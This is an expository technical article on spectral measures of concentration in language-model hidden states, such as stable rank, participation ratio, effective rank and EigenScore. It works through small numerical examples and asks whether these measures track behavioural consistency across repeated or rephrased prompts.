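# Spectral measures of concentration and dimensionality in language models, and whether they track consistent behaviour

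## Hidden states, singular values and consistent behaviour

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each fragment of text, it computes long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Spectral measures describe whether these points lie along a few directions or spread over many. The name comes from the spectrum of a matrix, meaning its singular values in descending order. Researchers have used these measures to compare the layers of a model and to flag answers that are probably wrong. Another hypothesis is that a model whose points concentrate along a few directions will also behave more consistently, giving the same answer when a question is repeated or rephrased. Testing this requires a measure of concentration and a measure of consistency, and there are several ways to obtain each.

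### From text to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network adds a further correction. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) studies four models of about seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 32 arrays of 1,024 by 4,096 numbers, plus one for the starting vectors.

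Only the last layer feeds the output directly. In the notation of Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, the step is

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{W}_U \mathbf{h}_t^{(L)},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t^{(L)}$ is the hidden state at step $t$ in the last layer $L$ and $\mathbf{W}_U$ is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which makes them probabilities. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the cycle starts again.

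Randomness enters only when the model samples tokens. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, the same prompt always gives the same hidden states, and two answers diverge only once the sampled tokens differ. A measurement on the prompt's hidden states therefore gives one value per prompt, however many answers are sampled. At most, it can explain why some prompts produce more agreement than others, not why two answers to the same prompt differ.

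### Three matrices from the same model

To study the spread of hidden states, researchers stack them as the rows of a matrix. Their choice of hidden states determines what the matrix describes.

One way to build the matrix is to take the hidden states of every token in a single text at a single layer. Medina and colleagues use the tokens of a generated response, and Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use those of a prompt. If the matrix's spectrum is concentrated, the tokens' hidden states point in much the same directions.

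A second matrix has one row for each of many prompts. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the last token's hidden state because attention in these models runs only backwards, so only that state can draw on the whole prompt. Skean and colleagues instead average each prompt's hidden states. A concentrated spectrum here means that the model represents different prompts similarly, which would be a defect if they were unrelated questions but a good sign if they were rewordings of one question.

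The third matrix requires several sampled answers to a single prompt. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.5 and kept one vector from each, the hidden state of the answer's last token in the middle layer. When the answers have similar meanings, the ten vectors are strongly correlated and most of the eigenvalues are close to zero.

The same formula can be applied to all three, which causes confusion. Skean and colleagues apply one entropy formula to the tokens of one prompt and to the averages of many prompts. A low value means repetitive tokens in the first case and poorly separated prompts in the second. Measurements within one text and across many texts can even move in opposite directions. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of 2,244 texts and found that the dimension of the token cloud within a text rose. They contrast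 this with an earlier result by Cheng and colleagues, who used last tokens across many prompts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the meaning that tokens within one coherent text share, which keeps the dimension near ten, whereas last tokens from unrelated texts share little and give values nearer forty. They estimate dimension from distances between neighbouring points rather than from the spectrum, but a spectral measure depends on the choice of rows in the same way.

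### Singular values on a small example

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and take the four states (7, −3), (3, −7), (6, −6) and (4, −4). Their average is (5, −5). Subtracting it from each state centres them on the origin and gives (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

For any line through the origin, we can drop each point perpendicularly onto it and add up the squared distances from the origin to where the points land. Singular value decomposition finds the line with the largest sum. In the example, this is the diagonal that rises to the right. The first two points lie on it, each at a squared distance of 8, and the other two land on the origin, so the sum is 16. The first singular value is the square root of that sum, 4. The next direction must be perpendicular to the first, which in two dimensions leaves only the other diagonal. Its sum is 4, so the second singular value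 is 2. The first singular value is twice the second, so the cloud is roughly an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

With 4,096 coordinates the search goes on in the same way, each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. In matrix form,

$$\mathbf{H} = \mathbf{U}\mathbf{S}\mathbf{V}^{\top},$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the directions, the diagonal of $\mathbf{S}$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, and $\mathbf{U}$ gives the position of each row along each direction, in units of the singular value. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows, often called the energy. Here the total is 20, and 16 of it, or 80%, lies in the first direction. Concentration is a matter of how large such shares are.

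Many papers speak of eigenvalues instead. The covariance matrix of a centred cloud $\mathbf{X}$ with $n$ points is $\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}/n$, and it records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are the directions just found and its eigenvalues are the variances along them,

$$\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2 / n,$$

which gives 4 and 1 in the example. The squaring matters when one reads results, because singular values in a ratio of 2 to 1 correspond to eigenvalues in a ratio of 4 to 1. Medina and colleagues, like Skean and colleagues, start from the Gram matrix $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{H}^{\top}$, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of rows. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $\mathbf{H}$, and it is the smaller matrix to handle when a text has fewer tokens than a hidden state has coordinates.

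Centring, the subtraction of the average at the start, is easy to overlook. If one skips it and decomposes the four original points, the singular values are about 14.3 and 4. The first direction now holds 93% of the energy, and it has turned by a right angle: it points from the origin towards the average, and the long axis of the cloud has dropped to second place. In general

$$\mathbf{H}^{\top}\mathbf{H} = \mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X} + n\,\mathbf{m}\mathbf{m}^{\top},$$

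where $\mathbf{m}$ is the average row. Centring removes the last term, which is whatever all the rows have in common. An uncentred spectrum can thus look highly concentrated merely because the cloud lies far from the origin, and massive activations (extremely large values, usually at the first token) can distort it further.

Papers differ in whether they centre the data and in which mean they subtract. Medina and colleagues and Skean and colleagues use Gram matrices that are uncentred by definition. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares similarity between hidden states with word-association behaviour, reports the uncentred version as a separate check. Chen and colleagues centre each answer's vector by subtracting the mean of its own coordinates, rather than the mean across answers, which preserves what the answers share. Ten identical answers would therefore give one large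 eigenvalue and nine zeros, before the small constant they add for numerical reasons, whereas centring across the answers would give ten zeros.

### What counts as consistent behaviour

The terms for behaviour are less settled than those of the linear algebra. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field and found no common definition of consistency, and some papers did not define it at all. They distinguish studies that vary the input from studies that hold it fixed and sample several outputs. They also warn that a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency by making the model produce tokens it would normally avoid. Behavioural consistency here means the degree to which a model's outputs agree across repetitions that should make no difference. The kinds of consistency differ in what is repeated.

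The plainest kind is agreement among repeated samples, where the prompt stays the same and only the draw changes. Let $n_a$ of $K$ repetitions give the answer $a$. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, define two scores that fit this case. One is the share of repetitions that give the most common answer,

$$\max_a \frac{n_a}{K},$$

and the other is one minus normalised entropy,

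$$1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 |A|}, \qquad H = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{K}\log_2\frac{n_a}{K},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available answers. Both equal 1 when all repetitions agree. In between they can differ. Say that a model answers a four-option question ten times. If seven answers are A and three are B, the first score is 0.7 and the second 0.56. If seven are A and the other three go to B, C and D, the first score is still 0.7 but the second falls to 0.32, because it registers how the minority scatters. It also depends on how many options one counts as available: with ten options, the seven-to-three split scores 0.73.

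Comparing free-text answers also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. Lee and Park turn each response into a vector with a separate sentence-encoding model and average the vectors' cosine similarities to the group's mean. This measure is also geometric, but it uses the encoder's vectors rather than the hidden states of the model under test.

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) estimates the probability that a model gets two phrasings of a problem both right or both wrong. On the two-option tasks in the paper, this shows whether the model's judgement stays the same. The paper illustrates the measure with three patterns of results that accuracy cannot distinguish, because all three are 80% accurate. A model that solves 80% of problems under every phrasing and fails the rest under every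 phrasing scores 1, while one that gets 80% of the phrasings of each problem right scores 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²).

Persona consistency is whether a model keeps the same character within a conversation or between sessions. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines an agent's identity consistency using independent runs of the same identity question, without inspecting hidden states. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires with answers on a five-point scale. They put the questions in 250 different orders at temperature 0, so sampling added almost no randomness. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters showed standard deviations above 0.3 points, and keeping earlier turns in the prompt made some small models more variable.

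Agents, meaning models that call tools over several steps, can vary between runs in their actions as well as their answers. Two runs can reach the same answer through different actions, so the two kinds of agreement need separate scores. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require looking up several documents, and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Scores also depend on how much detail is compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for passing them the same arguments.

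All these scores are imprecise when they come from few repeated runs. At 95% confidence, Mehta's worst-case bound on the error in the most common answer's estimated share is 0.43 for ten runs and 0.30 for twenty. The typical error is smaller, but a study that compares a spectral measure with agreement over five or ten samples is still using a noisy estimate of agreement.

### Consistently wrong

If a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and replies "Sydney" every time, both of Lee and Park's scores are 1 and its accuracy is 0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors and defines them strictly, as wrong greedy answers that agree in meaning with all of fifteen random samples.

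In Mehta's experiment, between 5.5% and 10% of tasks, depending on the model, combined stable behaviour with a wrong majority answer. These tasks accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on; for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Tosato and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made questionnaire answers more variable. In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known mistakes, after controlling for benchmark performance, although within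 any one model consistency did not predict which concepts it would get wrong.

Consistency and correctness often go together. Mehta's agents were right on 82–87% of the tasks where they followed at most two action sequences, and on 41–65% of those where they followed four or more. Much of that gap reflects the difficulty of the questions, since easy questions tend to get answers that are both stable and right. A spectral measure that predicts correctness may therefore predict consistency too, but this needs to be tested.

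### From concentration to consistency

Medina and colleagues give a reason to expect more consistent outputs when hidden states are concentrated. They argue that when a model has encoded a fact well, its hidden states keep to a tight, steady direction as it generates the answer, and that when it has not, they drift through loosely related directions. Their experiments could not test consistency across responses, because they generated only one greedy response per question. They instead measured how well their scores separated right responses from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues sampled several answers, but they also judged their measure by correctness.

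When the matrix contains hidden states from several sampled answers, a correlation between its spectrum and consistency is partly built in. Answers that mean the same thing tend to end in similar hidden states, so the spectrum is close to a measurement of agreement itself. A correlation would be more surprising for a matrix of the prompt's hidden states, because these exist before the model generates any answer, and nothing in their definition links their spread to how consistent the answers will be. It would be the sort of finding Novikova and colleagues had in mind when they called for research on the structural basis of consistency in models' representations. The direct test is to compute the spectrum for each of many prompts, sample several answers to each, and compare the spectrum with the consistency of the answers across prompts of similar length and difficulty.

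## The measures, their formulas and where they disagree

Every spectral measure reduces a long list of singular values to one number, and the measures differ in which part of the list counts most. Most of them start from the share of the energy in each direction,

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1. For a centred matrix they are also shares of the variance.

The spectra (10, 5, 2, 1) and (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) show how the measures disagree. Their total energies, which are the sums of their squared values, are 100 + 25 + 4 + 1 = 130 and 100 + 4 × 25 = 200.

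### Measures of the leading direction

The top share is $p_1$, the fraction of the energy in the first direction. It is 100/130, or 0.77, for (10, 5, 2, 1) and 100/200, or 0.5, for (10, 5, 5, 5, 5). It ranges from $1/r$, when all $r$ nonzero singular values are equal, to 1, when only one is nonzero.

Stable rank is its inverse,

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1},$$

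which turns a share into a count of directions between 1 and $r$. The two examples give 1.3 and 2. The measure goes back to the mathematicians Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin, who studied how well a random sample of a large matrix's rows can stand in for the whole. It also has another name. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, point out that a measure called NE Sum, the total of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest, equals the stable rank when the matrix is centred. Without centring, the two can differ widely.

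The top-singular-value ratio, $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, compares the first direction only with the second. It equals 1 when the two are equally strong, has no upper limit, and is undefined when there is no second direction. Some work treats it as a sign that a prompt is coherent. The ratio is 2 for both example spectra, although one has most of its energy in a single direction and the other has half its energy spread over four directions besides the first. With 4,096 coordinates and a ratio of 2, the top share can be anywhere from 0.1% (all the other directions are as strong as the second) to 80% (there is no third direction).

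The ratio can even move the wrong way, rising as the cloud spreads out. For example, if the first direction holds half the energy and one other direction holds the rest, the ratio is 1. If a hundred other directions share the rest equally, each holds 0.5% of the energy and the ratio is 10, because $\sigma_2$ shrinks as the remaining energy is divided among more directions. The top share is one half in both cases.

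The condition number looks similar. It is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, which gives 10 for the first example and 2 for the second. It measures how strongly small errors can affect the solution of a system of linear equations, and is a poor measure of how many directions the hidden states use.

### Counts of directions

The participation ratio takes in the whole spectrum:

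$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For (10, 5, 2, 1), the numerator is 130², or 16,900, and the denominator is 10,000 + 625 + 16 + 1, or 10,642, so the participation ratio is 1.59. The other spectrum gives 40,000/12,500, or 3.2. The ratio is 1 when one direction holds everything and $r$ when $r$ directions hold equal amounts. In *Differential Functionalism*, Balduzzi (2026) traces the measure to a 1970 condensed matter physics paper by Bell and Dean and notes that neuroscientists later applied it to the covariance of neural activity.

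Effective rank uses entropy instead of squares. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it in 2007 for problems in signal processing where one wants to lower the rank of a matrix. Ordinary rank counts the nonzero singular values, so it only takes whole numbers and treats a tiny value like a large one. They replaced it with

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

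and proved that the result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It reaches the lower limit when there is a single nonzero singular value and the upper one when all the nonzero values are equal. One of their examples is a 4 × 4 matrix with a correlation parameter. Its rank is 4 for any correlation short of perfect, whereas its effective rank falls from 4 at zero correlation to 3.08 at a correlation of 0.5.

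This definition computes the shares $q_i$ from the singular values themselves. Many later papers use the squared shares $p_i$, which can lower the effective rank considerably. With squared values, the first example has shares of 0.769, 0.192, 0.031 and 0.008. The entropy is 0.202 + 0.317 + 0.107 + 0.037 = 0.663, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 1.94. With unsquared values, the shares are 0.556, 0.278, 0.111 and 0.056, the entropy is 1.087 and the effective rank is 2.97. For (10, 5, 5, 5, 5), squaring gives one share of 0.5 and four of 0.125, so the entropy is 1.386 and the effective rank is exactly 4. Unsquared values give an effective rank of 4.76.

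Matrix entropy is the same calculation without the final exponential. On squared values,

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which runs from 0 to $\ln r$. Physicists know it as von Neumann entropy, a measure of how mixed a quantum state is. The link is formal: a covariance matrix divided by the sum of its eigenvalues has the mathematical properties of the density matrix that describes such a state. Skean and colleagues' entropy of the Gram matrix belongs to this group. An entropy difference of 0.69 between two layers looks small but means that the effective rank has doubled.

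Stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank on squared values are all members of one family,

$$N_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Setting $q = 2$ gives the participation ratio. As $q$ approaches 1 the formula tends to effective rank, and as $q$ grows without limit it tends to stable rank. At $q = 0$ it is the ordinary rank. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the big shares, and $N_q$ can only fall or stay level as $q$ rises. For any spectrum, therefore,

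$$\mathrm{sr} \le \mathrm{PR} \le \mathrm{erank} \le r,$$

which is the order of the values 1.3, 1.59, 1.94 and 4 in the first example. The participation ratio also cannot exceed the square of the stable rank, so a dominant first direction forces both close to 1. Effective rank has no such ceiling, because many weak directions can add up.

| Measure | Possible values | (10, 5, 2, 1) | (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) |
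|---|---|---|---|
| Top-singular-value ratio | 1 upwards | 2 | 2 |
| Top share | $1/r$ to 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Stable rank | 1 to $r$ | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Participation ratio | 1 to $r$ | 1.59 | 3.20 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 1 to $r$ | 1.94 | 4.00 |
| Effective rank, unsquared values | 1 to $r$ | 2.97 | 4.76 |
| Matrix entropy, squared values | 0 to $\ln r$ | 0.66 | 1.39 |

A cloud of points can have a fractional effective dimensionality, such as 1.94. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, defines this value as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. He warns against reading it as a description of the cloud's shape. For example, a cigar-like ellipsoid with an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 looks less like a flat disc than another ellipsoid with a value of 2.5.

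### One name, several formulas

Applying Roy and Vetterli's formula to the covariance of the hidden states, rather than to the hidden-state matrix, gives effective rank on squared values, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. Using squared values is therefore not simply a mistake. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, apply the formula to the covariance and cite Roy and Vetterli.

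Roy and Vetterli's justification for the name "effective dimension" gives a reason to square the singular values of hidden states. They consider random vectors whose variances along perpendicular directions equal the matrix's singular values, and form products of the components of $R$ such vectors, each with $M$ coordinates. Describing the products exactly takes $M^R$ coefficients, but a much smaller number $K$ is enough for the error to vanish as $R$ grows. The $R$-th root of $K$, which is the effective number of coefficients per vector, tends to the effective rank. For a centred hidden-state matrix, the variances are proportional to the squared singular values, so squaring preserves the interpretation.

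RankMe has changed in the same way. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) computes effective rank from unsquared singular values to judge image models without labelled data, adding a small constant to each share for numerical stability. It uses a smooth measure because rounding errors can make a zero singular value nonzero and so change the ordinary rank. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) computes "RankMe" from covariance eigenvalues, which makes it the squared version. That paper also gives the range as starting at 0, but the exponential of an entropy cannot be less than 1.

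The terminology varies in other ways too. Balduzzi uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio of the squared singular values, which would be 1.59 for the first example. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) apply a participation ratio to the unsquared singular values of a regression matrix, a formula that would give 2.49 for the first example. The effective rank reported for (10, 5, 2, 1) could therefore be 1.59, 1.94 or 2.97, depending on the definition.

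At realistic model sizes, effective rank can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed from squared or unsquared singular values. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, the first direction holds 90% of the energy, and the other 4,095 directions share the remaining 10% equally. The effective rank is 3.2 with squared values but about 3,390 with unsquared values, which would suggest that the states use most of the available dimensions. The unsquared result is so high because each weak direction holds only 0.0024% of the energy but has a singular value 0.5% as large as the first, and the 4,095 weak singular values add up to more than 20 times the first. Unsquared values always give a result at least as high as squared ones, but no fixed factor converts one into the other, so results from papers with different conventions cannot be compared.

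### The decay exponent and the log-determinant

Another approach is to describe how quickly the spectrum falls. Agrawal and colleagues introduced α-ReQ in 2022, on the assumption that covariance eigenvalues roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

On a plot with logarithmic axes, such a spectrum is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. An exponent of 0 means the spectrum is flat, and a large exponent means a few directions hold most of the variance. Agrawal and colleagues argued that representations are best when $\alpha$ is close to 1. They drew on a theoretical result that generalisation in linear networks is near-optimal at $\alpha = 1$ as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Li and colleagues find heavy-tailed spectra of this kind in language models and point out that the exponent has the advantage over effective rank of not changing with the number of coordinates.

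The exponent depends on which part of the spectrum one fits. For (10, 5, 2, 1), fitting the first two eigenvalues gives $\alpha = 2$, fitting all four gives 3.3 and fitting the last three gives 4.6. For (10, 5, 5, 5, 5), the first two again give 2, all five give 0.8 and the last four give 0. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted the line from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the way down the spectrum. The nine leading directions therefore do not affect their $\alpha$, which makes it nearly the opposite of the top-singular-value ratio. The fit also assumes a straight line. Garrido and colleagues object that this assumption fails for collapsed embeddings, which occupy only some of the available dimensions and are the cases a measure of concentration should detect.

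The log-determinant of a covariance matrix is the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues,

$$\ln\det \boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \sum_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

because the determinant is their product. It can take any value, and it measures volume. Del Giudice's tutorial shows why volume is different from dimensionality. It pictures four ellipsoids with the same volume, and hence the same determinant, whose effective dimensionalities run from 3 for a sphere down to 1.5 for the most elongated.

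Dividing every hidden state by 10 lowers the logarithm of each eigenvalue by 4.6 but leaves all the shares, ratios and counts above unchanged. A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Chen and colleagues' EigenScore, the average log eigenvalue over several answers to one prompt, avoids this by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, which also sets the lowest possible score. If nine of the ten eigenvalues from ten answers are zero, they contribute −6.2 to the average with a constant of 0.001 and −8.3 with a constant of 0.0001. EigenScores are therefore comparable only between runs with the same constant and the same scale of hidden states.

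### Intrinsic dimension

All these measures are linear, meaning they describe how the cloud extends along straight lines. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, possibly curved, where the data lie. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point, but its participation ratio is 2, because it extends equally in two directions. Stretching a flat sheet of points changes its spectrum but leaves its intrinsic dimension at 2. The estimator TwoNN uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours, $\mu_i = r_2(i)/r_1(i)$, and its estimate for $N$ points is $N/\sum_i \ln\mu_i$. In a high-dimensional cloud the two distances tend to be nearly equal, so the estimate is high. Viswanathan and colleagues' dimensions for prompts are of this local kind and should not be compared directly with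 effective ranks. The two kinds of measure can also have opposite relations to performance. Across 260 vision models, Arputharaj and colleagues found that accuracy on a standard image test tended to be higher when intrinsic dimension was lower (a rank correlation of −0.60) and, more weakly, when RankMe was higher (0.24).

### Which part of the spectrum counts

Two small changes to the singular values (10, 5, 2, 1) show where each measure is sensitive. The first changes only the tail, by dividing the energy of the last direction equally among four, so the singular value 1 becomes four values of 0.5. The second changes only the top, by giving the first two directions equal energy, so both singular values become about 7.9. Both changes keep the total energy at 130.

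| Measure | Original | Tail divided | Top two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-singular-value ratio | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.08 |
| Participation ratio | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.16 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 1.94 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| Effective rank, unsquared values | 2.97 | 3.70 | 3.07 |

Stable rank and participation ratio respond strongly to the largest singular values, and little or not at all to how the rest of the spectrum is divided among the smaller ones. Effective rank computed from unsquared singular values responds strongly to that division and only weakly to the largest values. Effective rank computed from squared values falls between the two, closer to the participation ratio.

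Arputharaj and colleagues ran a broader test on artificial power-law spectra with 100 to 5,000 dimensions. Stable rank changed fastest when the spectrum was almost flat, where RankMe barely changed. By the formulas, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 with 1,000 dimensions cuts the stable rank from 1,000 to 557, because the first eigenvalue is then well above the average, while RankMe drops only to 999. The condition number was most informative for very steep spectra and least informative for nearly flat ones. The researchers concluded that no single measure was sensitive across the whole range of shapes.

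Dividing by the number of dimensions does not make models of different widths comparable either. In the same test, RankMe and stable rank, each divided by the dimension, still fell as the dimension rose whenever the spectrum decayed as a power law. Garrido and colleagues recommend comparing RankMe only between runs of the same training method, because other things besides rank affect performance.

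### Why NerVE reports four measures

*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) reports several measures at once to address this problem. It examines the feed-forward step in each layer of a language model, before and after the nonlinear function, and treats each token in a batch as one row of a centred matrix. These rows are internal activations of the feed-forward step, not hidden states as defined here, but the same reasoning about spectra applies.

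Two of the four measures are matrix entropy, also called spectral entropy, and the participation ratio. They were chosen because entropy responds to the middle and tail of the spectrum, while the participation ratio responds to the large eigenvalues. If entropy rises while the participation ratio stays level, variance has moved within the tail and the dominant directions have kept their shares of it.

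Their third measure, eigenvalue early enrichment, adds up the shares from the largest downwards and compares the running total with the straight line that a flat spectrum would produce:

$$\mathrm{EEE} = \frac{2}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - \frac{k}{D}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. It is 0 for a flat spectrum and close to 1 when the first few directions hold nearly everything. Jha and Reagen include it because spectra with the same entropy and participation ratio can still distribute their variance differently.

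The fourth measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the spectra before and after the nonlinear function. It averages their shares and measures how far each spectrum departs from that average, on a scale from 0 to $\ln 2$. Because it pairs eigenvalues by rank, it is 0 if the directions rotate while their variances stay the same.

They rejected the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue because it is sensitive only to the extremes. They also wanted measures with fixed bounds, to make models easier to compare. The top-singular-value ratio meets neither requirement, as it depends on only two values and has no upper limit.

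The measures can contradict one another. In the earlier spectrum, the first of 4,096 directions held 90% of the energy and the rest shared 10% evenly. If training gathers that energy into just two directions, with 80% and 20%, the participation ratio rises from 1.23 to 1.47, which looks like expansion. Effective rank on squared values falls from 3.2 to 1.6, which looks like collapse, and early enrichment rises from 0.90 to almost 1. The participation ratio rises because the first direction has lost some of its dominance, while the other two measures mainly reflect the disappearance of the long tail. Jha and Reagen list a joint rise in participation ratio and early enrichment as a pattern to watch for, and interpret it as a few new directions gaining variance while the rest stay near zero.

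One of their experiments shows the risk of relying on a single number. It compared several constraints on the feed-forward weights of a GPT-2 model without normalisation layers. Fixing the weights' lengths gave the highest participation ratio, above 600, but that model predicted text less well than one with a different constraint, whose early enrichment stayed lower throughout training.

Early enrichment has a weakness of its own in wide models. The formula simplifies to

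$$\mathrm{EEE} = 1 - \frac{2\bar{\imath} - 1}{D}, \qquad \bar{\imath} = \sum_i i\,p_i,$$

where $\bar{\imath}$ is the average position of the variance in the ranking. If the other directions are empty, (10, 5, 2, 1) and (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) both score above 0.999 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, although their effective ranks differ by a factor of two. Jha and Reagen acknowledge that the measure saturates in highly concentrated spectra and advise using the participation ratio there. Another piece of their advice does not hold up. They prefer the participation ratio to entropy where the total amount of variance matters, but doubling every eigenvalue leaves both unchanged, as their own table of properties implies. To register the total, one has to report it separately, as the sum of the eigenvalues.

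Reporting several measures also requires computing the full spectrum. To save time, software often computes only the largest singular values. When Jha and Reagen kept 512 of 3,072 directions after the nonlinear function, the participation ratio was off by 54% with one approximation method and by 95% with another. Using every direction but only a tenth of the tokens gave an error of 10%. Although large eigenvalues dominate the participation ratio, its numerator is the square of the total variance, which includes the small eigenvalues too.

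## The ratio of the top singular values as a measure of prompt coherence

The proposal is to judge how coherent a prompt is from the first two singular values of its hidden states. One runs the prompt through the model, without generating an answer, and takes the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. These become the rows of a matrix, whose singular values give the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

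Under the proposed interpretation, a ratio well above 1 means that one theme dominates the prompt, and a ratio near 1 means that at least two themes are about equally strong.

This recipe doesn't specify which layer to use, whether to centre the rows or scale them to equal length, or whether to include the first token, whose massive activations can dominate the spectrum. No standard definition appears to settle these choices, and no study appears to have validated the ratio against independent judgements of prompt coherence. The closest published work either measures something else or uses the ratio for another purpose.

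### Related measures in published work

Prompts that give a model an identity are a natural place to test this ratio, because they are meant to impose one theme on everything that follows. *From Direction to Magnitude* (Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas, 2026) examines whether such prompts leave a recognisable geometric trace in the hidden states. It uses five geometric measures, the main one concerning the curvature of graphs, but the abstract does not mention a singular-value ratio.

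They compared an identity prompt with a generic assistant prompt of the same length and with a 26-token baseline. As a model responds, its successive hidden states form a trajectory, and the researchers linked each state to its nearest neighbours. Each link has an Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which is positive when the neighbourhoods of the two linked states are closer together than the states themselves, and negative when the link connects separate regions. The researchers measured how far the curvatures under two prompts differ using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into another. They then used permutation tests to check whether randomly relabelled trajectories would differ as much.

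In the base version of Gemma-4-E4B, the identity prompt changed the directions of the hidden states (a separation of 0.034, p = 0.002). In the instruction-tuned version, the effect was not significant when measured by angle alone (p = 0.439), but it was when vector length was included (p = 0.042). Two other models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not show this shift from direction to length. By feeding the models fixed text in place of their own answers, the researchers attributed about 30% of the difference in cosine similarity to the prompt, so most of the difference presumably came from what the models wrote.

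A p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence in a study with five measures and four models, and the paper is a working draft. If the shift is real, scaling every row to unit length before computing a ratio would discard the difference that remained in the instruction-tuned model. But a recognisable trace does not establish coherence, and the tests concern hidden states rather than consistent behaviour.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination detector, comes closer to the proposed formula. It slides a window along the generated tokens, joins each token's vectors from several layers, and computes $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, which is the square of $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. It feeds this ratio and 21 other spectral features to a small recurrent network trained on labelled examples. Its baseline is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the spectrum that pure noise would produce in a large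 matrix. In noise no direction stands out, so the ratio is close to 1. A direction that the tokens share produces a separate large eigenvalue only if it is strong enough to rise above the noise.

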